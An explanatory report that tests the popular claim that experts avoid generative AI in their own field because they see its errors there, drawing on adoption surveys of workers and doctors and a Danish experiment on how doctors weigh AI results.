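# Do experts avoid generative AI because they see its errors in their own field?

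## What is the claim about experts and AI errors, and how could it be tested?

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images on request. Professionals mostly use it through a chatbot or assistant built on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and answers by predicting what should come next. These models make mistakes, and someone with years of training in a subject seems well placed to notice them. This has led to a popular claim that experts avoid AI in their own field because they see its mistakes there, but trust it too readily in other fields.

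*AI and the Gell-Mann amnesia effect* (King, 2025) gives a typical case. Julian King, a professional evaluator, often has an AI assistant write a first draft on a topic he knows well. The draft is never quite right, and he always ends up correcting nuances and putting the text into his own voice. But when he asked the chatbot Perplexity in a supermarket which gluten-free flour to use for a fish batter, it recommended white rice flour, and he took the advice with no idea whether it was good. The batter came out crispy and a little bland.

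In his own field, King mostly corrects the nuance and tone of AI output, which is different from catching false statements. A poor batter spoils only one dinner, but King worries mainly about a case with higher stakes, in which an evaluator asks AI to summarise the literature on an unfamiliar subject, cannot tell whether the summary is sound, and bases a whole evaluation on it.

### From newspapers to chatbots

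The name comes from *Why Speculate?*, a speech about the press that the novelist Michael Crichton gave to the International Leadership Forum in La Jolla, California, on 26 April 2002 (Crichton, 2002). He described a newspaper reader who starts with an article on a familiar subject, such as physics for the physicist Murray Gell-Mann or show business for Crichton. The reader finds the article full of errors, sometimes with cause and effect reversed, but then turns the page, forgets what they know, and reads the foreign news as if it were more accurate.

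Crichton called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect because he had once discussed it with Gell-Mann and, he joked, because a famous name would make both himself and the effect seem more important. He argued that people behave differently in ordinary life, where they soon discount anyone who keeps lying to them. He also cited the legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, which means "untruthful in one part, untruthful in ..."

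Crichton offered no study of newspaper readers. His speech attacked speculation in the media, and he announced at the start that he would speculate too, "without any factual support". Later versions make the claim sound firmer. King writes that Crichton coined the term after watching Gell-Mann experience the phenomenon, which is more than Crichton reported. A Wikipedia definition that bloggers quote calls it a "cognitive bias", as if psychologists had measured it.

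Some people recognise the pattern in themselves. In *the Gell-Mann Amnesia effect*, a computer scientist who works on gravitational-wave astronomy describes spotting weaknesses in the machine-learning parts of physicists' papers and then accepting the physics parts without question. But the computer scientist has a reason to trust the physics, since physicists wrote it. *Gell-Mann checks* points out that an error in one subject is evidence about another only if the source treats both alike.

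Bloggers applied the idea to chatbots with few changes. Best of AI's *You can’t spell “Gell-Mann amnesia” without LLM* (2024) summarises a post from April 2024 that criticises people who learn new subjects from AI despite its subtle errors. On Jim Nielsen's blog, *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia* rewrites Crichton's passage so that the user reads one answer with exasperation, starts a new chat, and reads the next with renewed faith. *Both lose their magic when talking about something you know* (2025) comes closest to the claim about experts. Its author keeps meeting people, including lawyers, accountants, marketers and engineers, who find that AI handles nearly everything except their own line of work.

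The phrase "Gell-Mann amnesia" has also been extended to predictions about jobs. In April 2026 the blogger ubernostrum, whom strypey (2026) quoted on Mastodon, wanted a word combining "LLM" and "Gell-Mann amnesia" for people who expect AI to take over every job but their own. Someone could make that prediction and still check every answer AI gives them.

### Errors, use and trust

A hallucination is a false statement or invented source that a model presents as fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way. *New sources of inaccuracy* separates such errors from human misinformation because they come from a probabilistic system with no intent to deceive and no grasp of accuracy. These errors are hard for readers to spot because they look right. In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), three popular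 chatbots were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and all three got both the title and the year wrong. Kalai, one of the paper's authors, could see this at a glance, but anyone else would have had to look the thesis up. The time and effort needed to find out whether an output is right is its verification cost, which in this case was lower for Kalai than for other readers.

Adoption means using a tool for some part of one's work, while reliance means letting its output decide or shape a piece of work. Bloggers illustrate the claim with an anecdote in *Both lose their magic*, but the professionals in it who complain about AI in their own line of work also use it there frequently, and review and revise what it produces. They have adopted AI but rely on it little. If "avoid" means "do not adopt", these people are evidence against the claim.

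Trust in a tool is well calibrated when a person's estimate of its reliability matches its actual reliability, and excessive when the estimate is too high. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 tax questions correctly. A user who expects about 80 right answers is well calibrated, one who expects 98 will accept too many of its answers, and one who expects 40 will reject good ones. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives the older terms from automation research, which calls over-reliance "misuse" and neglect of a useful aid "disuse".

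Automation bias is following a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. It produces errors of commission, where people act on bad advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion, which psychologists have studied in experiments, is avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than the alternative. The popular claim implies that the same person shows algorithm aversion at work and automation bias at home. Neither can be established without measuring how well the tool performs. For example, an accountant who stops using a chatbot that is bad at tax law has learned from its errors and is not showing algorithm aversion.

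"Own field" needs to be defined narrowly. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes scientific experts as people who know a small "crevasse" of frontier knowledge deeply and rely on colleagues' reputations for most of what lies outside it, and even for much of what lies inside. A cardiologist may therefore be close to a layperson on rare skin diseases. Miessler, in *Avoid the AI Expertise Trap*, describes the boundary as gradual, with AI sounding smarter the further a topic is from the centre of one's expertise. A study that codes people simply as "doctor" or "lawyer" will make any effect harder to detect.

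### Four propositions

The popular claim bundles together four statements, each of which can be true or false:

1. Experts catch more AI errors in their own field than outside it.
2. Those errors make them use AI less in their own field.
3. They use AI more, or trust it more, outside their field.
4. What they learn about AI in their own field fails to change what they expect of it elsewhere.

A programmer might catch nearly every AI error and still use AI all day, because running the code quickly shows whether it works. Such a programmer would fit the claim that experts detect AI's errors but not the claim that they avoid AI.

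The cleanest test of whether experts spot more AI errors in their own field is to give the same people AI answers from their field and from another, with a known number of errors planted in each set. The researcher has to count both the errors caught and the correct answers wrongly rejected, because a specialist who rejects every answer will catch every error without any skill. Catching more errors in their own field without rejecting more correct answers would support the claim, while equal scores in both fields would refute it.

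Everyday experience cannot replace such a test, because specialists probably ask harder questions about their own subject than about others. A tax lawyer might ask about an obscure exemption at work and about a museum's opening hours on holiday. The lawyer would see more errors at work even without being better at spotting them there.

Most of the work in designing a test is choosing the questions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested whether people keep trusting an assistant that is always wrong, using 30 questions with two possible answers on physics, probability, logic and general facts. In a preliminary study, people got 47% of them right, slightly worse than chance, while their average confidence was 64.3%. Questions like these can represent a field outside someone's expertise, because people don't know the answers and are only partly aware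 of that. A study of experts would need one set of questions that is easy for one profession and this hard for another, and a second set for which the reverse is true.

To test whether errors lead experts to avoid AI, a researcher could randomly assign some experts to a tool that makes visible mistakes in their field and others to a tool that makes few, then record how much each group uses its tool over the following weeks. If use fell in the first group compared with the second, that would support the claim. If use stayed level but experts spent longer checking the output, the errors would have changed how much they relied on the tool, but not whether they used it. Interviews in which people say they stopped using AI because of errors are weaker evidence, because people may cite errors as a respectable reason for a decision they made on other grounds.

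Testing whether experts trust AI more outside their own field requires people who work in two fields and know one better than the other. *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (Hayati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 such people, including a specialist in explainable machine learning who was working on virology and an operations researcher reading labour economics. Twelve rated their confidence in their primary area at 8 or higher, but only four did so for their secondary area. Each used ChatGPT and its Deep Research mode, which searches for sources and writes a cited report, for one to two weeks in 2025. They relied on the tools for background in their secondary field and checked the output more closely in their primary one.

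Comparing the same person across two fields is a better design than comparing doctors with lawyers because it removes many differences between people, such as age or interest in technology. However, the study required at least half of each participant's goals to address interdisciplinary needs, so participants did not freely choose how much to use AI in each field. They also judged for themselves whether an exchange had succeeded, and nobody scored the answers for accuracy. The result is consistent with people relying on AI more outside their field, but it cannot show that they rely on it too much, because they may have needed more help there. To show overreliance, a researcher would have to check the answers in both fields and compare the error rates with what the participants expected.

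**Carry-over.** Belief carry-over is the effect of a tool's performance on one task on what a person expects of it on another. Crichton's "amnesia" amounts to saying that there is none. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, built a way to measure it. A participant first estimates how likely an LLM is to answer question *x* correctly. The participant then sees how the model answered a different question, *x′*, and revises the estimate. The carry-over is the second estimate minus the first:

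Δ = b(*x* | *x′*, *f*) − b(*x* | *f*)

where *f* is the model and b is the participant's belief, between 0 and 1, that it will get *x* right. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, Δ was zero. The researchers then deliberately sought out pairs likely to change people's minds, so their full set of 18,972 responses overstates how often beliefs move. They recruited from Prolific, an online panel, and did not match questions to anyone's profession. The method adapts easily to experts: let *x′* be a question in the expert's own field that the model gets wrong, and *x* a question from outside it. A clear fall in the estimate would refute the proposition.

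A Δ of zero would support the proposition as worded, but it would not show that "amnesia" is the cause. The expert may have forgotten the error, or may remember it but think it irrelevant to the new subject. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by reminding half the participants of the error just before they give the second estimate. If the reminder lowers their trust, forgetting was part of the cause.

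Individual cases give mixed evidence. In April 2026 the researcher Sam Illingworth asked the chatbot Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written about poetry workshops on environmental change. The summary included the claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study was qualitative, had nothing to do with memory and contained no such figure. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) admits he caught the error only because the paper was his own. But he now asks for the original source of every number and of every statement he intends to repeat, whatever the subject. He also finds that newer models have almost stopped giving him invented references, and that the usual fault is now a summary that overstates a real source. Because lessons about a tool can go out of date, any test of whether people apply them outside their own field has to record which model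 they used and when.

### What a survey of use leaves out

Most of the available data measure what share of a profession has tried a chatbot and how often they use it. Suppose such a survey found that lawyers use AI less for legal research than for planning holidays. AI errors would explain that, but so would a client's confidentiality terms, an employer's ban, fear of liability, access to a good legal database, or the fact that lawyers can often answer a legal question faster than they can check a chatbot's answer. Hayati and colleagues found another reason among the researchers they studied, who had trouble delegating the search for novelty in their primary field.

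Asking people how many errors they have seen does not solve this problem, because use affects how many errors people see, and seeing errors can affect use. If an engineer asks a tool 200 questions a month and it is wrong 5% of the time, the engineer will see about ten errors, while a colleague who asks ten questions will see perhaps one or none. Across a firm, the people who had seen the most errors would be the heaviest users, even if each error made them slightly less keen to use the tool.

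Better surveys ask about beliefs separately from behaviour. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) asked researchers who write code to describe one specific, recent use of AI and then rate their confidence in doing the task without AI, in the tool's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the output. The format came from an earlier survey of knowledge workers, in which confidence in oneself and confidence in the tool were correlated with critical checking in opposite directions. A question about frequency of use would not have shown this. But respondents had to name a primary AI tool before they could describe how they used it, so an expert who had given up on AI after one bad error would have had no tool to name.

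## How widely do professionals use generative AI, and does use fall with expertise?

About half of US employees now use AI at work, though many of them use it rarely. In August 2026, 53% used it at least a few times a year and only 16% used it every day, according to Gallup's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that 21% used AI at least occasionally when Gallup first asked in 2023. The earlier waves in the table come from three Gallup articles by Andy Kemp: *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026), which drew on 23,717 employees, and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026).

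| Gallup survey | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 46% | 26% | 12% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

In August, about two in five users turned to AI less often than a few times a week.

AI use is most common in desk jobs. In late 2025, according to Kemp, 66% of employees who could reasonably do their jobs remotely used AI, compared with 32% of other employees. Use was highest in technology (77%), followed by finance (64%), colleges and universities (63%), professional services (62%) and schools (56%), and lowest in retail (33%). Daily use is much less common. In August 2026, it was 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, and Gallup found no other industry above 17%.

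An industry employs clerks as well as specialists, so rates by occupation are more useful for a question about experts. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) calculated these rates using data from nearly 14,000 US workers. They also compared the rates with "exposure scores", which other researchers had built to predict where AI could help most. The predictions below use a score for how many of an occupation's tasks a worker could finish in half the time with help from a language model and suitable software.

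| Occupation | Use generative AI at work | Predicted from exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87% | 55% |
| Chief executives | 80% | 52% |
| Special education teachers | 71% | 39% |
| Construction equipment operators | 61% | 20% |
| Customer service representatives | 30% | 61% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 17% | 61% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 8% | 54% |

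Several highly trained occupations exceed the prediction, whereas they should fall short of it if expertise generally kept people away from AI. The largest shortfalls are in clerical work. Bick and colleagues suggest that workers with more say over how they do their jobs face fewer barriers to using AI, while clerks often handle confidential records under fixed procedures. The rates for single occupations are uncertain because the researchers included any occupation with at least 20 respondents. With so few people, a rate near 50% could be off by more than 20 points in either direction, which may partly explain why construction equipment operators rank so high.

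### Why surveys disagree

The survey behind these occupational figures found that 45% of US workers used generative AI in May 2026, while Gallup's figure for the same quarter was 52%. The two surveys asked different questions. Bick and colleagues defined generative AI, named ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and asked respondents to answer yes or no to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Gallup asks how often employees use AI in their role and counts everyone who answers a few times a year or more. Gallup would therefore count someone who asked a chatbot for help twice last winter, but that person might well answer no to Bick and colleagues' question.

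Occasional users could account for the whole difference. Gallup's 52% consists of 30% who used AI at least a few times a week and 22% who used it less often. If about a third of that 22% would have answered no to the yes-or-no question, the two surveys would agree. The samples also differ, as Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling and covers people aged 18 and over who are employed by organisations. Bick and colleagues surveyed people aged 18 to 64 from a commercial online panel, with quotas and weights to match the US population.

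A looser definition of AI use does not always produce a higher estimate. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% of US employees use AI at least weekly, based on a two-year study that Gallup ran with two other organisations. Gallup's own August survey found a higher share, 32%, even though it counted only employees who used AI at least a few times a week. Use rose during this period, so different survey dates may explain the gap.

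Surveys outside the United States also word their questions differently. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that 51.8% of workers in Korea used generative AI for work. The OECD (2026) reports that 41.1% of employed people across its member countries used it, but this includes use outside work. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) analyses a 2024 European survey that asked about AI that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations". A worker could say yes after using only a decision-support program with no generative AI.

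Use also depends on access. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* (2026) reports that 26% of employees without management duties used AI at least a few times a week in the second quarter of 2026. In organisations that make AI tools available to staff, the figure was 46%. A survey of one hospital or law firm that has just bought a chatbot licence will therefore tend to find more use than a survey of the whole profession.

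The largest gap is among financial advisers. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) found that 12% had used ChatGPT for work, while Bick and colleagues found that 80% of personal financial advisers in the United States used generative AI. The Danish survey covered only ChatGPT and ran from November 2023 to January 2024, while the American one covered all generative AI products and ran from August 2025 to May 2026. The two job titles may also cover different work.

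### Widespread but shallow

News reports in September 2026 said that AI had reached about 80% of occupations but that its use was shallow in most of them. The finding comes from Bick and colleagues, who call current adoption "widespread but shallow". They showed each respondent the ten most important tasks for their occupation from O*NET, a US government database of jobs. Respondents ticked the tasks they performed, 4.7 on average, and those who used generative AI at work marked the ones the AI regularly helped with.

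In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but at least half did in only about 40% of occupations, weighted by size. The shares were much lower for individual tasks. Fewer than 3% of tasks had AI use by a majority of the people who perform them, and no task exceeded 70%. Even in an occupation where four in five people use AI, they use it for different parts of the job.

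"Shallow" here describes adoption, not reliance, since a worker who lets a chatbot write an entire report and one who asks it for a better title would give the same survey answer. Working time is a closer measure of reliance. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports from the same survey series that generative AI took up 6.3% of all work hours in May 2026. If users and non-users work equally long weeks, that is about 14% of a user's time, or five to six hours in a 40-hour week.

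Bick and colleagues then asked what predicts whether a person uses AI for a particular task. The task accounted for about 11% of the variation in use. Adding education, race, sex and age raised this to only 13%, although groups could still differ by several percentage points. The figure rose to 44% when the researchers included each person's overall tendency to use AI, because some people use it for much of what they do while others with similar work use it for almost nothing.

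That personal tendency could partly reflect a low opinion of AI's accuracy, but also skill with the tools, curiosity or a supportive boss. In organisations that have adopted AI, Gallup found frequent use among 78% of employees who strongly agreed that their manager supports it, and among 44% of the rest. Bick and colleagues could not separate most of these explanations with their survey, so they tested one, that people learn to use AI in one setting and then apply it in others.

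Users who had started at least six months earlier used AI for 0.43 more tasks than recent starters. The comparison included only current users, so it missed anyone who had given up and can't rule out that people use AI less as they see more errors.

A second test, which avoids part of this problem, looked at workers who have many tasks for which other people commonly use AI. These workers were also more likely to use AI for their remaining tasks and outside work. Bick and colleagues estimate that using AI at work raised the probability of using it outside work by about 50 percentage points. Avoiding AI at work but using it at home, as the popular claim describes, is not the typical pattern in this sample. The estimate assumes that, within a broad group of occupations, workers with more of these tasks were not already more inclined to use AI. The researchers could not reliably compare workers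 within narrow occupations, because those workers have nearly the same tasks.

### Accountants, teachers, journalists and translators

Accountants work with data, where AI use is common, but they also check records, where it is rare. Bick and colleagues found that 58% of people who analyse data for trends used AI for that task, as did 55% of those who prepare data for analysis. Only 8% of those who check documents for accuracy or compliance used AI to do it, although the task's exposure score predicted 28%. The researchers think regulation, privacy and liability may hold back use for such checks. These rates cover all occupations, so the rates for accountants may differ. Gallup's high figure for finance is a poor substitute for data on accountants, because the industry also employs bank tellers, 18% of whom use AI.

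More than half of people who work in schools use AI at least a few times a year, and the US estimate for special education teachers is 71%. Bick and colleagues say AI can help with lesson planning without much training. They found the lowest use in tasks involving physical activity or direct contact with people, which suggests that teachers use AI more for preparation than in the classroom.

Journalists took up chatbots early. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 11 Danish occupations and found that 41% of workers had used ChatGPT for work about a year after its launch. Journalists and marketing professionals were the most likely to have used it, and the share among marketing professionals was 65%. Journalists spend much of their day finding information and editing text. Among American workers whose occupations formally include these tasks, 35% used AI to gather information and 45% used it to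 edit.

Editing is also a large part of a translator's work, but translators' use of generative AI is harder to measure. Their software included machine translation long before chatbots appeared. Bick and colleagues described generative AI to their respondents as AI that creates text "in response to prompts", and a translator who corrects a draft that the software produced automatically might not think of this as generative AI. The researchers treat their figures as a lower bound because people may overlook AI built into other programs.

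### Education, seniority, experience and skill

Degrees, seniority, length of service and ability relate differently to AI use, though people often treat them as interchangeable signs of expertise.

Use rises with education. The OECD reports a gap of around 21 percentage points between education levels for use of any kind, and in Korea graduates use generative AI more than other workers do. Much of this difference is probably due to the jobs graduates hold. A degree is also a weak measure of expertise in a particular task, because a historian who moves into marketing has the same degree in both jobs.

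Use also rises with seniority. In the second quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 51% of leaders used AI at least a few times a week, compared with 36% of managers and 26% of employees without management duties. The gap has widened since 2023, when the figures were 17%, 15% and 9%. Leaders have more desk work and often better access to tools, but access explains only part of the difference. Where employers provide AI, 67% of leaders used it frequently, compared with 46% of employees without management duties. However, these figures compare kinds of work more than levels of expertise, because running a department is a different skill from knowing its subject.

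Comparing ranks within one profession is more informative. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) studied Microsoft's introduction of programs that write and change code from typed instructions. Senior engineers were slightly more likely than others to try one of these tools, and junior engineers were slightly less likely. One developer explained that experienced colleagues can divide work into pieces small enough for the AI and then review the result. On this account, being able to spot errors makes people more willing to use AI, contrary to the popular claim.

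The claim that use falls with expertise has some support when expertise is measured by years of experience. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024), which reports the Danish survey of 18,000 workers, found that younger and less experienced people used ChatGPT more. In a conference version of the paper, use was 0.7 percentage points lower for each additional year of experience. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) found the same pattern among 760 scientists who write code, but the correlation between programming experience and frequency of use was only −0.12, so experience would account for 1% to 2% of the variation in use.

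Errors are only one possible reason for this decline. Age may be another, since experienced workers tend to be older. The OECD found a 53.6-point gap by age in the use of AI for any purpose, far larger than the gap by education. Beginners may also have more to gain. Humlum and Vestergaard cite earlier research in which less expert workers benefited most from generative AI. An experienced lawyer who can write a routine contract clause from memory saves little time by asking AI for one, even if the answer is perfect.

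None of these surveys tested how well respondents knew their field, so pay is the nearest substitute. The Danish researchers linked their survey to official records and found that ChatGPT users had earned slightly more than non-users before the chatbot existed, even though they had spent less time in their jobs. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) likewise reports that American AI users are more likely to hold good-quality jobs already. Pay depends on much besides ability, including the employer and the willingness to change jobs. Still, the Danish users did not earn less than non-users for their level of experience, as we would expect if seeing AI's errors drove the most capable people away.

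## What do doctors use AI for, and what do they refuse?

Doctors use AI mostly to read and write text, and less often to help with a diagnosis. Few reject it altogether. The most detailed figures come from the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), for which the American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US doctors between 15 January and 2 February 2026. The doctors ticked which of 17 listed AI applications they use in their practice. The table shows seven of these applications.

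| Application | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

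Doctors' most common use of AI is summarising medical research and standards of care, and this use tripled in two years. A doctor who asks for a summary of the treatment guidelines for heart failure is using AI for medical knowledge, and a mistake in the answer could affect a patient. If doctors avoided AI in their own field, we would expect them to use it for billing and letters but not for questions like this.

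Only 17% of doctors use AI to help with diagnosis, but not all of the rest are refusing to. Some have no such tool, and others do work in which it would be little help. Among doctors who considered this use relevant to their practice, 45% already used AI for it or expected to by the end of 2026. Doctors also expect AI to help most with diagnostic ability and efficiency. Some of the 17% may be using software that reads scans, which isn't necessarily generative AI.

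### Where "over 80%" comes from

The AMA's headline for the survey was that more than 80% of physicians use AI professionally. The exact figure, 81%, combines the 72% of doctors who use at least one application with the 9% who were unsure which applications their practice offers. The remaining 19% reported none.

The doubling in the title of the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* is measured from 2023, when 38% of doctors used at least one application. Respondents could not answer "unsure" that year, so the comparable figure is 72%, still nearly double. The list of applications also grew from 15 to 17 between 2024 and 2026. Only 1,342 of the 1,692 doctors answered the question.

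Doximity, an online professional network for doctors, found slightly lower use. TechTarget reports that 63% of the 3,151 members Doximity surveyed were using AI in January 2026, up from 47% the previous April, and that only 5% had no interest in it. *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (Hughes, 2026) reports that more than 65% used it daily or weekly by August. Members of an online network may be keener on technology than other doctors, so these figures could be too high for the profession as a whole.

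In November, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) described a survey in which many physicians used AI to review medical literature and make clinical decisions despite concerns about its accuracy.

### AI at work and at home

In the AMA survey, 77% of doctors used AI at least once a week outside work, including 35% who used it daily. Compared with the 17% who use it for diagnosis, these figures can make it seem that doctors trust AI on everything except medicine, as the popular claim would predict.

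But the two questions measure different things. The question about private life covers "any AI system", including internet search with AI and customer service chatbots, so a doctor who reads the AI answer at the top of a search page counts as a user. The question about work covers particular applications that doctors have made part of their practice, and doesn't measure how often they use them. It is fairer to compare the shares of doctors who use AI at all in each setting, which are 88% in private and 72% at work. The work figure should probably also include some of the 9% who were unsure.

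Doctors also have less freedom to use AI at work than for personal tasks such as finding a recipe. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Use Among Physicians Has Doubled, AMA Survey Finds* notes that hospital doctors must confirm that their own AI tools meet certain institutional requirements before using them, and that some platforms could share patients' data with outside developers.

In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 Danish primary care physicians whether they used generative AI at work and in private life. About 52% used it for work and 65% in private. On a scale from 1 to 5, the doctors rated its helpfulness at about 4.2 for summarising patient records and 3.9 for administrative tasks. Their average rating was lower for clinical decisions, which need the most medical judgement, but at just under 3.5 it was still above the middle of the scale.

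Even this 13-point gap does not show that doctors distrust AI in medicine, because people do different things at work and at home. To show distrust, a researcher would have to ask the same doctors about using AI for similar tasks, such as summarising a medical article and a rental contract, with no patient data in either.

### Health care workers and doctors

Health care workers as a group use AI at work less than other American workers do. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026), about one in three health care workers in a March 2026 US Census Bureau survey had used AI at work in the previous week, compared with 41% of workers in other occupations. The survey included 6,277 employed adults. After adjustment for age, education, household income and employment characteristics, the gap grew from about 8 percentage points to 12.2.

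The survey covered 11 work activities, and the largest gaps were in tasks that have little to do with medical knowledge.

| Activity | Health care workers | Other workers | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating ideas | 19.6% | 36% | 22.2 points |
| Administrative tasks | 17.4% | 29.9% | 16.1 points |

Medical care was the only activity for which health care workers used AI more than other workers did, by 11 points after adjustment. The popular claim implies the opposite, but this is weak evidence against it because most other workers provide no medical care. The questionnaire also didn't define "medical care", so some people may have counted questions about their own health.

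The survey behind the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) defined AI to include voice recognition and virtual agents, so a nurse who dictated notes could count as a user. It included no question about why people used or avoided AI, and its response rate was only 10.4%.

Other data suggest a smaller gap. In Gallup's late-2025 survey, 41% of health care workers used AI at least a few times a year, compared with 46% of all employees, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Employee-leader AI use gap persists*. Daily use was 13% in health care and 12% overall. Health care employers don't seem to be behind either. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early autumn 2026, compared with 24.6% of all US businesses.

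The Census comparison is also weak evidence about doctors, because it groups them with nurses, technicians and support staff. Doctors use AI more than their colleagues do. *Health Care Professionals’ Perceptions of AI in Clinical Practice*, a survey of 2,235 staff, found that 24.9% of physicians used AI at work every day, compared with 8.1% of other staff. In Saudi Arabia, *Attitudes, perceptions, and factors influencing the adoption of artificial intelligence* found that 66.9% of physicians had ever used medical AI, compared with 40% of nurses. The hospital staff with the most medical training are therefore among the most likely to use AI, although they also have more desk work and more control over how they do it.

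Many health professionals know too little about AI to have rejected it because of its mistakes. *Use, Concerns, and Perspectives on AI in Health Care* surveyed 1,625 health professionals and students in France. Of those who answered the questions on training and confidence, 6.6% had received any training in AI and 9.2% were very confident in using it for diagnosis, while 78.3% wanted training. *Prepared Or Unprepared?* (2026) found that 92.6% of 761 health workers in Nigeria had heard of AI in health care, but only 59.1% could correctly define basic AI concepts. Some of the low confidence may still come from bad experiences with AI rather than lack of practice, and neither set of figures distinguishes the two.

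### Familiar and unfamiliar patients

Researchers can test this more closely with AI assistants that answer clinical questions, because they can see what a doctor does with the answer. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), primary care physicians wrote plans for patients in 200 scenarios, read an AI recommendation for each, and could then revise their plans. Some scenarios came from primary care, and others from emergency, inpatient, or specialist care.

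The doctors kept their original plan in 22.1% of the primary care cases, 13.5% of the emergency and inpatient cases and 7.5% of the specialist cases. They relied on AI less where they knew more, which is consistent with the popular claim. But they were far from avoiding AI even in the familiar primary care cases, where they changed their plans more than three-quarters of the time.

The doctors may have kept their plans for reasons other than spotting errors in the advice. With AI, the share of their plans that followed medical guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70% overall, and from 30.2% to 60.4% in specialist cases, where they had more to correct. Because the advice was mostly good, trials that include deliberately wrong advice are a better test of whether doctors notice mistakes.

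### The Danish experiment

A doctor who ignores an AI tool may distrust AI, or may have found that this tool is poor. Huang and colleagues separated these explanations by giving doctors equally accurate information under two labels. They invited every primary care clinic in Denmark to a survey on treating infections, without mentioning AI. The 372 doctors in the final sample came from 346 clinics, or 21.5% of those invited, and each received 500 kroner (about $78).

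Each doctor read six invented cases of women with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. Antibiotics work if bacteria are the cause, but other conditions produce similar symptoms, and a laboratory culture to check for bacteria takes two to four days. Doctors therefore often use a dipstick, a urine test that gives an immediate but unreliable result.

For each case, doctors estimated the probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a positive or negative result and answered both questions again. Huang and colleagues randomly assigned 193 doctors to see a dipstick result and 179 to see the output of an AI tool, which predicted the laboratory result from the patient's medical history and current dipstick test. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance in *AI adoption in primary care*.

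The AI tool was a hypothetical prediction program, not a chatbot, and it gave no advice on treatment. The experiment therefore tests how doctors respond to a result labelled "AI", but cannot show how they would respond to a chatbot's fluent answer with references.

Both groups learned that their result had a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it detects 80 of every 100 infections, and a specificity of 60%, meaning that it correctly clears 60 of every 100 patients without one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, then gives the same answer for both labels:

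odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of infected patients who get a result divided by the share of uninfected patients who get it. It is 0.80 / 0.40 = 2 for a positive result and 0.20 / 0.60 = 1/3 for a negative one. A doctor who starts with a 50% chance of infection, or odds of 1 to 1, should move to 67% after a positive result and to 25% after a negative one.

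The dipstick moved doctors' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average. With the AI label, the shift was 7.6 points (41%) smaller.

Much of this difference came from doctors who largely ignored the AI tool. Huang and colleagues classed doctors as "non-adopters" if their estimate moved by less than three points in at least four of the six cases. In the AI group, 34.1% of doctors were non-adopters, compared with 6.7% in the dipstick group. The remaining doctors responded to a positive AI result as strongly as to a positive dipstick.

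The doctors did not make full use of negative AI results. Huang and colleagues calculated how much weight the doctors gave each result, on a scale where 1 is the weight Bayes' rule prescribes.

| Result | Dipstick, all doctors | AI tool, all doctors | AI tool, without non-adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.07 | 0.87 | 1.26 |
| Negative | 1.12 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

A negative result is more informative than a positive one here, and doctors learn in training that a negative dipstick of this kind helps rule out infection. They had no such rule for the AI tool and treated its positive and negative results as about equally informative. This also affected treatment. Of the doctors who had planned to prescribe antibiotics, about 40% changed their minds after a negative dipstick, but the share was 15 percentage points lower after a negative AI result.

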